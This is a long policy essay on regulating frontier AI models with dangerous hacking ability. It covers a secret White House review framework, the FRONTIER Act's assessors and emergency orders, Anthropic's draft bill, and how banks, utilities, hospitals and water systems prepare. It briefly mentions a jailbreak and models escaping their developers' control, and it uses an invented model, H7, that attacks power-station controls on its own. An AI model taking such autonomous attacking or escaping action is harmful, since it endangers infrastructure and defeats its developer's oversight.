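The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) set out what outsiders did not know about it, and there is no sign that the White House had released it by early December. One unknown is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that would be a loss, because the British AI Security Institute produced some of the best independent measurements of Mythos Preview.

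Critics on the left and right think the scheme is voluntary only in name. On June 26, two weeks after the government used export controls against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch around July 8. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this the functional equivalent of licensing. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

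No law required OpenAI to agree, so "licensing" overstates the government's formal power, but it describes the incentives fairly well given what had just happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but worries that one could do so secretly to help friends or punish enemies. For example, the administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and turn down the Democrats. The order's stated purpose for early access would not justify that, but with secret criteria, few people could spot it.

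### Routine checks under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with fixed duties. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require a frontier developer to publish a report on each new model, covering its intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. The report would be due "before, or concurrently with" release, so officials could receive it on the same day customers receive the model. A developer that first shares a model confidentially for security reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could send the report to Commerce and publish it later.

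Large developers also need an annual audit. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework and can see unredacted records. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The audit can expose a company that ignores its framework, but the company may release several models between audits.

The licensed assessors, or IVOs, would watch the largest developers more closely and judge whether their precautions are good enough. To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, it reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report again within seven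 days. Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time.

The standard IVOs apply is weak. A developer passes if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. An IVO applying this literally could approve a model with $10 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, since the expected loss is only $500 million. The disaster may also harm people who don't share in the benefits.

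The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a disaster. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection should attract more firms to the work, but it leaves losing a licence as the main penalty for a careless assessment.

### Emergency orders

If an IVO finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral. An emergency order can suspend a model or restrict only certain users, uses or means of access. For instance, it could allow a model to run only with a particular safeguard. With such an order, Commerce could have responded to June's jailbreak without singling out foreign nationals.

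The secretary normally starts with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the secretary can issue the order first. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order only by making new findings based on the facts at that time.

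Halden is an invented developer in the bill's largest tier. It has nearly finished training a model called H7, and its engineers already use an early version. Its IVO finds that H7 can break into power stations' control systems without human help, and that Halden's safeguards do not stop it.

| Date | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO decides that H7 poses an imminent catastrophic risk | |
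| March 4 | The IVO refers H7 to the secretary | 72 hours after its decision |
| March 6 | The secretary serves a provisional order stopping all use of H7 | Lapses by April 20, after 45 days |
| March 9 | Congress receives a copy | 3 days after the order |
| March 16 | Halden applies for a hearing | 10 days after service |
| April 15 | The secretary rules against Halden | 30 days after the application |
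| April 17 | The secretary issues a final order | Must come before the provisional order lapses |
| April 18 | Halden sues in federal court in Washington | Court sets a schedule by April 28 |
| May 10 | Halden adds safeguards and asks the secretary to lift the order | |
| May 24 | The secretary grants or refuses the request | 14 days after the request |
| July 16 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

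At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a phrase the bill does not define. Another official may run the hearing, but the secretary, who issued the order, decides the outcome. Halden has a harder task in court because the judge can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it. The losing side can appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

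Halden has to wait 42 days for the final order before it can bring an ordinary court challenge. It could shorten the wait by applying for a hearing on March 6. The secretary would then have to rule by April 5, and the provisional order would lapse no later than April 12, after 37 days. If the secretary missed the deadline for a final order, Commerce could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. This protects companies from repeated temporary bans, but it could also leave a dangerous model unrestricted because an official missed the deadline.

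The penalties are heavy enough to matter even to a rich company. Halden could owe $70 million for using H7 for a week in defiance of the order, and anyone who wilfully broke it could face up to ten years in prison.

The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but can keep a provisional order from the public. Congress would know about the provisional order, which is an improvement on what happened in June. The bill should still require a brief public notice of provisional orders, because customers who suddenly lose a product need to know whether their own systems are at risk.

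### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal court for an order to stop a model and prove an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

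The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

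Evaluators would have to tell Commerce about an imminent risk within 72 hours, as under the FRONTIER Act. But they would only have to register with Commerce, and could certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, although the draft would override many state laws. He does think the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

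Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's experience with a "capricious executive branch". Anthropic has an interest in making itself hard to shut down, but its fear is reasonable after the June shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would let a future secretary order a similar one that could last more than a month before ordinary court review.

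But the draft overcorrects, because in an emergency Commerce might have to gather technical evidence for a judge while the model was already helping attackers. A better compromise would let the secretary stop a model immediately for about seven days, after which the order would end unless a judge extended it. The judge could see classified evidence in private and would weigh the harm on both sides. This would limit a politically motivated order to about a week while still letting the government act before a trial.

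### The case for mandatory vetting

None of these schemes requires the government to decide, before release, whether the public should get a particular model. Sexton thinks this is the main gap in the FRONTIER Act. Third Way proposes reviewing every frontier model to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" and barring any model that fails from public sale.

Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could do the review. Sexton notes that CAISI could more easily use secret intelligence but would be more exposed to White House pressure. Sexton also notes that government agencies can be slow. IVOs might be quicker and less political, but the companies they assess would pay them. Trusted defenders would get each model first under either arrangement, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit. Third Way wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, more than six times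 its current budget.

Sexton's best argument is that mandatory review already exists in practice, without rules. He asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way they treated the jailbreak of Anthropic's model, given the models' similar capabilities. He cites a comparison of coding ability, which is weak evidence that the models were equally good at hacking. But a written process would at least let outsiders check whether the government had applied the same test to both.

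The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers to keep the system voluntary. It says developers could give CAISI materially stronger models a few weeks before release without any new law. It warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever controls it later. June's events support that warning, but they also show that a president can already use an old statute as one. The choice is therefore whether to create a limited power with published rules or leave presidents to improvise one with few rules.

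Congress could make mandatory vetting more practical by limiting it to whether a model crosses a published hacking threshold and whether its safeguards hold up. A reviewer can test both and then set conditions for release, whereas nobody can certify that a general-purpose model is safe in every respect. Most models would also not need a full review.

The law must specify what happens if the reviewer misses its deadline. If the model then has to wait, an underfunded office could block it without ever making a decision, but if the developer can release it, the same office will let some dangerous models through. For cyber capabilities, release after the deadline seems the better default, as long as the reviewer can get one short extension by giving written reasons. A model that might help make a biological weapon may justify the opposite rule, because people can't be protected from such a weapon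 as quickly as software can be patched.

### Whether 30 days is enough

The White House considered a 90-day period before settling on 30 days. The forum commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called that a very small concession compared with what its author had expected.

Thirty days is probably enough for testing if CAISI or the NSA has staff ready. The bigger problem is that the model may change during the review. Some early testers of Mythos Preview received a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners were using, and another two months of testing the weaker version would not have closed that gap. Developers should have to submit the version they intend to release, and resubmit it for a shorter test if they improve it.

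Thirty days is much too short for fixing the flaws the model finds, since the usual disclosure deadline alone is 90 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The partner stage therefore needs its own timetable, based on how quickly software makers patch the most important flaws. It also needs a maximum length, or a slow software maker could hold up a release indefinitely.

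Independent assessors would use some of the available time, which the Federation of American Scientists considers manageable. The assessors could use less of it by working alongside the NSA from the first day.

### Review before internal use

A model can do damage before its release. The Hugging Face hack began in a test environment, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never meant to release. A review tied to the release date would come too late in both cases.

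The FRONTIER Act covers internal use. Emergency orders can stop it, IVOs must assess it, and large developers must summarise its risks every three months by default. But a company could use a new model internally for almost three months before its next summary.

Requiring government approval before any internal use would go too far. Developers produce many versions of a model during training and need to run them to learn whether they are dangerous. Reviewers could not keep up, and companies might respond by testing less. A rule that applies once a model first tests above the hacking threshold would make more sense. The developer would then have to notify the government, guard the weights more closely, and keep the model away from the open internet. The developer could continue testing while officials reviewed its precautions.

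### Delay for defenders

Under the order's timetable, banks and utilities may wait up to 30 days while the government examines a model that could help them find flaws in their own systems. If open and foreign models are four to seven months behind the leading U.S. models, the full 30-day wait would use up roughly 14% to 25% of the defenders' head start.

The delay is unnecessary in most cases. A few vetted defenders could start using the model on the same day as the government, under the same security rules. Officials would lose the chance to examine it before any partner did, so a model that seemed likely to escape or help make a biological weapon should stay with the testers for longer. But there is little reason to keep a model from the people who fix software flaws when its main danger is that it can find them.

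Tiered release also raises the problem of deciding who counts as a defender. The order has no public criteria for this, and a small hospital is less likely than a large bank to know whom to ask for access. Published criteria based on what an organisation protects would be fairer than letting access depend on its contacts in Washington or at an AI company.

### The advantage to established companies

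Large developers can keep cleared staff, lawyers and a security team ready for a review. A start-up may have none of these, and a month's delay could use up a larger share of its cash. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big companies have read the White House framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wants the administration to publish the framework.

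Publication would remove the least defensible part of this advantage. The cost of the review is harder to avoid. The FRONTIER Act places its most expensive duties on the largest companies, and it asks Congress's auditor to report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and whether they are independent. A capability-based review would catch some smaller companies too, so the government should pay for their first test. Exempting a small company with a dangerous model would put the public at risk to save the company a modest bill.

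### Open weights and foreign releases

Emergency orders are least useful for models with downloadable weights. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its report when it releases the weights, so thousands of people might have copies of the model before an official has read the report.

An order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights independently could probably keep using them. For a model above the hacking threshold, the developer should therefore have to submit its report and complete the review before publishing the weights. This would burden open-source developers more than others, but they are the only ones who cannot withdraw a model after release.

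An American company could not avoid the FRONTIER Act by launching in London first, because the bill covers releases in foreign as well as interstate commerce. Its definition of a developer is also broad enough to include a Chinese company doing business with Americans, but collecting a fine from such a company would be very difficult if it had no U.S. staff or assets.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, argues that limits on American releases could slow U.S. innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. A review lasting several months could well do both. A 30-day review of the few models that cross a high threshold would do much less harm, especially if American defenders could use those models during the review. CAISI could also test a foreign open-weight model as soon as it was released, without its developer's permission, and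 warn banks and utilities about what it could do.

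## Preparing banks, utilities and hospitals for new attack capabilities

A bank or water company can only patch specific software, so it needs to know which of its programs a new AI capability puts at risk and what to do about machines it cannot fix in time. Designating the capability could trigger steps to help, but no official now has the power to order all of them.

| Step | What happens | Who would order it |
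|---|---|---|
| Warning | Operators learn what the capability can attack and how soon attackers may have it | The designating authority, through CISA and the sector risk management agency |
| Early access | Chosen defenders use the model to search their own systems | The designating authority, as a condition of release; today it depends on agreement with the developer |
| Priority patching | Operators fix the most exposed systems first | Bank supervisors, grid regulators, the health department, or water regulators |
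| Temporary safeguards | Operators isolate machines they cannot patch | The same regulators |
| Exercises | Staff practise working without the affected systems | The sector risk management agency, with CISA |
| Report back | Operators count what they have fixed and what is still exposed | The sector's regulator, which passes totals to the designating authority |

Bank supervisors could already order most of the preparations banks need to make, because they can examine a bank and make it correct unsafe practices. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is responsible for the security of the water sector, has much less power. In 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after states and water associations challenged it in court. Unless Congress gives the EPA or the states clear authority, a designation might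 do little more than warn water utilities.

Some machines have no patch because the manufacturer has gone out of business, and others cannot be shut down long enough to install one. Their owners can take them off the internet, limit which computers can connect to them, or run them by hand. These safeguards make an attack harder but leave the flaw in place, so regulators should set a date for a permanent fix. Exercises can test whether staff can run a pumping station or admit patients without the usual software. The final reports would help the designating authority decide when to relax its restrictions on the model.

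### The April 7 meeting

The government gave its first known warning about Mythos Preview to the largest banks in person. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced the model, Bessent and Powell met five bank chief executives at the Treasury: Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Jane Fraser of Citigroup, David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo. Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. The executives were already in Washington for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest banks, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*.

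Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published an account of what officials said. The public learned of the meeting from the press two days later. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the Treasury did not immediately respond to questions (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say*). On May 1 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, acknowledged the meeting in a speech and called such discussions "extremely beneficial" (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*).

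Several of the banks could act on the warning because they had access to the model. JPMorganChase was a Glasswing partner. Within about a week, Solomon said that Goldman Sachs was using it for defence, and Morgan Stanley was testing it. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reports that the Treasury's technology team was still seeking access at that point.

A short statement of what banks should do would have helped the thousands of smaller banks that were not invited. Officials had some reason to be discreet, since a public warning from the Treasury might have alarmed depositors, but Anthropic's announcement that day left little to keep secret.

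### Legal exposure, and a procedure for future meetings

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, argues that the missing record also created a legal problem for the banks that attended. In Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, he identifies three ways the warning could count against a bank after a later breach.

Shareholders could sue the directors. Under Delaware law, a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks and respond to warning signs. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream, the state's Supreme Court let shareholders pursue a claim against directors who had no system for monitoring food safety. No court has decided whether a personal warning from the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair is a sign the board must act on. These suits are hard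 to win, and Delaware judges have dismissed similar claims over cyberattacks on Marriott and SolarWinds.

Investors could also complain about a bank's public filings. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose material cyber risks and describe how the board oversees them. If a chief executive hears of such a risk at the Treasury, the company's lawyers must decide whether its filings are still adequate. Without a written record, they have to rely on the executive's memory.

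Shah's third concern is the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies with unreasonably weak security. Regulators may expect more of a company that has received a warning, because it knows more about the risk. This argument is weaker for banks because the commission's governing statute exempts them from its enforcement. But banking agencies can enforce the same ban on unfair practices, and Shah notes that a private plaintiff could use the same standard in a lawsuit.

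He proposes that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators issue joint guidance with CISA. It would have four parts:

1. Officials would say in advance what justifies a meeting. The conditions would include a credible assessment that a model far exceeds earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws, evidence that it works on software banks actually use, and a finding that ordinary supervisory channels are inadequate. Officials could still call a meeting in other circumstances.
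2. The most senior executive of each institution would attend in person. The list would cover systemically important banks, other financial firms that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has designated, and major energy and healthcare organisations.
3. The agencies would send attendees a written summary by a fixed deadline. It could stay confidential under the legal privilege that protects bank examinations.
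4. Each institution would give the summary to its board's risk committee, document its response, and include the findings in its regular risk assessment.

Shah also responds to the objection that agencies may prefer to leave no record because litigants can demand documents and a written warning sets a precedent that limits what supervisors can do later. He replies that the meeting had already limited their freedom. The executives left knowing they had received an important message, and their lawyers began working out what it required without help from the agencies. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell were discussing the warnings on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by April 23, which gives his account some support.

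There is a good argument for a written summary. It could hurt a bank by proving what the bank knew, but it would also protect a bank that did what officials recommended.

The other parts need more legal force than Shah gives them. He says the procedure would not alter any institution's obligations, yet he wants to require attendance and reports to boards. In 2021 the banking agencies adopted rules confirming that supervisory guidance does not bind banks, and they have no authority over hospitals or power companies. The privilege for bank examinations may not protect a summary sent to a hospital. Congress could settle these points in a designation statute. It should also require a version of the procedure for smaller institutions, because Shah's list would leave out community banks and most utilities.

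### What supervisors did next

U.S. bank supervisors still discuss the risk in general terms. On September 29, Bowman said that boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents, but that supervision should vary with a bank's size and complexity, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026).

On November 4 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), named after the administration's term for AI, covers only banks' normal business activities. It has parts on cybersecurity, outside suppliers and keeping services running. It also covers AI agents, which federal banking agencies had left out of their guidance all year, as Pape (2026) noted in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The framework is useful, but it deals with a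 bank's own AI, so a separate instruction would have to set deadlines for patching after a new attack capability appears.

Recent policies may also make it harder for examiners to press banks that are slow to fix security flaws. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap these policies, which raise the threshold for criticising banks and escalating those criticisms. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports concern that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled threats. A higher threshold can spare banks arguments over minor paperwork, but a serious unpatched flaw can become an emergency in days. Regulators could keep the policies and make an exception for flaws that a designated capability can exploit.

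Banks, for their part, complain that their 36-hour reporting deadline is a binding rule, while the regulators' promise to tell banks within 72 hours about breaches of the regulators' own data is in an unenforceable memo (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). To limit what a thief could take from regulators, banks should report only totals for unpatched systems and let examiners inspect the details at the bank.

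The government's cloud-security programme, FedRAMP, was more specific. On June 16 it gave companies that supply cloud services to federal agencies until December 7 to adopt new rules on detecting and fixing flaws (FedRAMP, 2026). Some of these companies also serve banks and hospitals, so those customers may benefit too. The health and energy departments do not appear to have published a comparable response to Mythos.

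Japan brought in a wider group than the United States did in April. On May 14 its Financial Services Agency launched a working group that included financial institutions, the central bank, technology companies and Anthropic's Japanese arm, according to MLex's *Japan moves to address cybersecurity threats from Mythos, frontier AI* (2026). In Britain, the Bank of England planned to discuss Mythos in its existing operational resilience group and its AI task force, but its governor, Andrew Bailey, said in late May that British banks had still not worked out access to the model. Talking to the developer early did not guarantee access, but the working group gave Japan a known place to raise the problem.

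### Help for smaller operators under the executive order

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA until July 2 to release binding directives and other guidance. The Federal Register text required CISA to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand federal programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools, and help others get security tools and services, including state and local authorities and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". This help can include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

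CISA issued the main directive on June 10. Binding Operational Directive 26-04, announced by CISA (2026), tells federal agencies to rank flaws by four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether attackers have already exploited the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them

Federal civilian agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, and they had 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). In some cases they must also check whether someone broke in before the patch arrived. On October 27, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

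These directives cannot bind hospitals or private utilities. CISA only "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to follow this one, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. A large bank might copy the system fairly easily, but a rural hospital would still need somebody to install the patches, and the order provides no new money for that.

Designation would also make it harder to rank flaws by urgency. CISA's list of exploited flaws includes only those that attackers have already used, whereas a designation should warn people earlier. A model that writes exploits well could make thousands of flaws easy to attack automatically. If CISA gave them all a three-day deadline, operators would not know which to fix first. CISA should reserve the shortest deadline for flaws that the model has exploited in tests and that affect exposed systems.

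CISA may not have enough people for this work. In June it was adopting "ruthless" prioritisation as it took on new AI duties with a depleted workforce (PYMNTS, *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push*, 2026). *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's October strategy set a year-long timetable for reviewing its services as it rebuilt after staffing cuts. CISA was also missing from public discussions of the White House AI task force. Experts said its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

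### Readiness in four sectors

No federal agency appears to publish figures that compare staffing, old equipment and patching times in finance, electricity, health care and water. This is a serious gap because a regulator cannot set a sensible deadline without knowing how long the work takes. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) from CSC 2.0, the successor to a cyber commission that Congress created, describes the country's overall cyber defence as "stalling and, in several areas, slipping".

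The most useful patching figures cover all industries together. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers were using. The median time to patch had risen from 32 days to 43, about 14 times the three days that CISA allows for the most dangerous flaws.

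| Sector | Evidence on readiness | What slows a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Regular examinations; serious flaws still common | Decades-old software connected to newer systems |
| Electricity | Mandatory standards for the larger operators; little recent public data on patching | Equipment that can stop only during planned outages |
| Health care | A proposed 15-day patching rule; a huge breach at a shared supplier | Medical devices that need the manufacturer's approval or cannot leave patients |
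| Water | Attacks on control equipment in summer 2026 | Few technical staff and many scattered sites |

Finance probably has the strongest defences of the four sectors, but testers still find serious flaws there. Synack, a company that sells security testing, found 3,215 flaws at its financial customers in 2025, 6% fewer than the year before. But Kutler and Weldon show that the share Synack rated high or critical rose from 28.6% to 31.4%, so the number of serious flaws grew slightly, from about 980 to about 1,010. Synack's customers may not be typical, and the company benefits from demand for testing.

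Mandatory grid standards give larger electricity operators 35 days to review new patches and another 35 to install them or plan a safeguard, but many small local utilities fall outside those standards. The time available can also shrink quickly. Mythos Preview's industrial-control results changed within a month, so a regulator who decided in April that power companies could wait would soon have had to revise that decision.

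A proposed federal rule from January 2025 would give healthcare organisations 15 days to patch critical flaws and 30 days to patch high-risk ones. Hospitals depend heavily on other companies' products, so even one that met those deadlines could suffer from an attack on a supplier. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, disrupted hospitals across the country, and the health department's count of people affected reached about 190 million in 2025.

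Water utilities may be in the weakest position. In November 2024, the EPA's inspector general reported that a scan of 1,062 large drinking-water systems had found serious flaws at 97, which served about 27 million people. The scan did not cover the smallest systems. This summer, hackers attacking the sector targeted operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Starks (2026) reports in *Here’s how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that, according to government auditors, federal agencies have not completed required security steps for their own operational technology.

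Suppose a flaw affects the controllers at 200 pumping stations, and a water company has two technicians who can each update and test two stations a day. They would need 50 working days, or ten weeks. A bank might patch 200 similar Servers overnight. If a regulator gave both three days, the water company would miss the deadline, but a ten-week deadline would let the bank leave its servers exposed for longer than necessary.

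A water company with 200 controllers might be able to disconnect them all from the internet in a day. Regulators could therefore set a common three-day deadline for isolating exposed machines wherever that is safe, and a separate patching deadline for each sector. Fifteen days may suit many hospital computers, while a power-plant controller might have to wait for the next planned outage. A hospital should not have to disconnect a device that is keeping a patient alive, but it could monitor the device's network traffic and keep a spare ready.

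The Energy Department's national laboratories could speed up the slowest cases. Rosen and Covino want them to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators on tools that find and fix flaws in control equipment. A laboratory could test a patch once on a common controller so that hundreds of small utilities wouldn't each have to, though local staff would still need to install it.

### Choosing trusted partners

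Section 3(b)(iii) of the order covers the joint selection of trusted partners, whose early access is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The section sets no selection criteria and does not specify whether the small hospitals and utilities in section 2(c) qualify.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible, and wants the published criteria to depend on what an organisation does. Another risk is that access will become a reward for cooperation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies outside the voluntary framework may be less likely to be selected as trusted partners.

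Good criteria would cover how much harm an organisation's failure would cause, whether it can keep the model secure, whether it has people to fix what the model finds, and how many others would benefit. If one place were left on the list, the candidates might be a bank with 10 million customers and a company that runs the core software of 600 community banks, each with 20,000 customers. The software company should usually get the place, because the large bank would mainly search its own code, while the software company would help protect 12 million people and 600 banks that could not use the model themselves.

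One example is Broadridge, which supplies technology to much of the financial industry and joined Project Glasswing in June to examine its own systems. Giving similar access to the makers of hospital records software or water-pump controllers could help more small operators than giving the model directly to a few of them.

### Large firms first

Letting the largest firms start early makes sense because they have the staff to use the model and a failure at one of them could spread. Kutler and Weldon cite a warning from International Monetary Fund staff that extreme losses from a cyberattack could strain banks' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. A small first group is also easier to secure against theft of the model or its findings.

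Those left out may gain or lose. If a large bank finds a flaw in a common operating system, the system's maker can fix it for everyone. But fixing a flaw in the bank's own code protects only that bank, and attackers may turn to easier targets. Even a shared fix carries some danger, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch, and a utility that takes 43 days to install it would be exposed for most of that time.

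Smaller banks could also face a legal disadvantage. Thomas Vartanian, who runs the Financial Technology & Cybersecurity Center, told Kutler and Weldon that banks will have to decide whether they need Mythos or something similar to meet the legal standard of care. If courts came to expect banks to use such tools, a community bank could be liable for not using one it could not obtain. Bowman said in May that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, a Glasswing partner, has warned against concentrating these tools among "the few with the cash and the headcount".

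The government could give large firms and shared suppliers access to the model first, on condition that they promptly report flaws in common software to the software's maker. Giving it to every small utility would be a poor solution, since many could not check its findings or fix the flaws, and someone could steal access from more places. Before a maker published a patch for a serious flaw, CISA could warn small operators which machines to isolate and arrange technicians for those without staff. Courts and regulators should judge a small bank by whether it acted on that warning, not by whether it had the model.

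## Precedents in financial regulation

Bank supervisors can make a bank fix a dangerous flaw using the power over unsafe banking that Congress gave them long before AI models could find such flaws. Financial law also offers the closest American precedents for designation. Since 2010, a council of regulators has been able to place a company in a legal category because of the damage it might do to others.

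The table compares five schemes. Under section 113, Title VIII and the EU's act, regulators designate particular companies. The rules for bank suppliers and brokers apply to every firm in those businesses.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides | On what finding | Main duties | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 113 | A financial company that is not a bank | Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) | Its distress or activities could threaten U.S. financial stability | Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards | Hearing, then federal court |
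| Dodd-Frank Act, Title VIII | A payment or clearing utility | FSOC | Its failure could spread losses or cash shortages | Risk standards, examinations, notice of major changes | Hearing, then federal court |
| Bank Service Company Act | Services a supplier performs for a bank | Congress, in the statute | None needed | Examination by bank supervisors | Mainly by contesting a formal order |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A technology provider to financial firms | Three EU supervisory authorities | Its failure would disrupt financial services widely | Information requests, inspections, recommendations | Written response, then EU courts |
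| Securities Exchange Act | Brokers who deal with the public | Congress, in the statute | None needed | The rules of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body | Appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, then federal court |

### FSOC's power over nonbank companies

Some of the worst failures of September 2008 were at companies other than ordinary banks, including the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer American International Group (AIG). Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury secretary chairs the council, and most of its ten voting members are heads of federal financial regulators.

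Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) put a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary, must find that the company's "material financial distress", or the size, mix or interconnectedness of its activities, could threaten U.S. financial stability. The statute lists ten factors for them to consider, including the company's debts, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it.

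*Regulation by Threat*, a law review article by Schwarcz and Zaring, describes how FSOC used this power in its early years. FSOC first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then studied those companies using public and regulatory data. If a company still looked dangerous, FSOC notified it and invited it to submit evidence. After a first vote, the company could contest the proposed designation in writing and at a hearing before the final vote. In an emergency, FSOC can act first, but it must notify the company quickly and allow a later hearing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §5323*.

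The Federal Reserve must apply stricter standards to a designated company than to companies that pose less risk. The standards cover capital, liquidity, stress tests and a plan for winding up the company if it fails. FSOC must review each designation at least once a year. The company has 30 days to sue, and the statute, as published by Justia, limits the court to deciding whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious".

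FSOC could not have designated Anthropic under section 113, no matter how much Mythos Preview worried officials at the April 7 meeting. The section covers only companies whose financial activities account for at least 85% of their revenue or assets. FSOC does have an AI working group, which U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) mentions in its account of the July 15 meeting. FSOC can also recommend that its member agencies tighten their own rules, but an agency can refuse if it explains why.

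### Four designations and how they ended

| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC lifted it by six votes to three |
| GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC lifted it unanimously, with one member recused |
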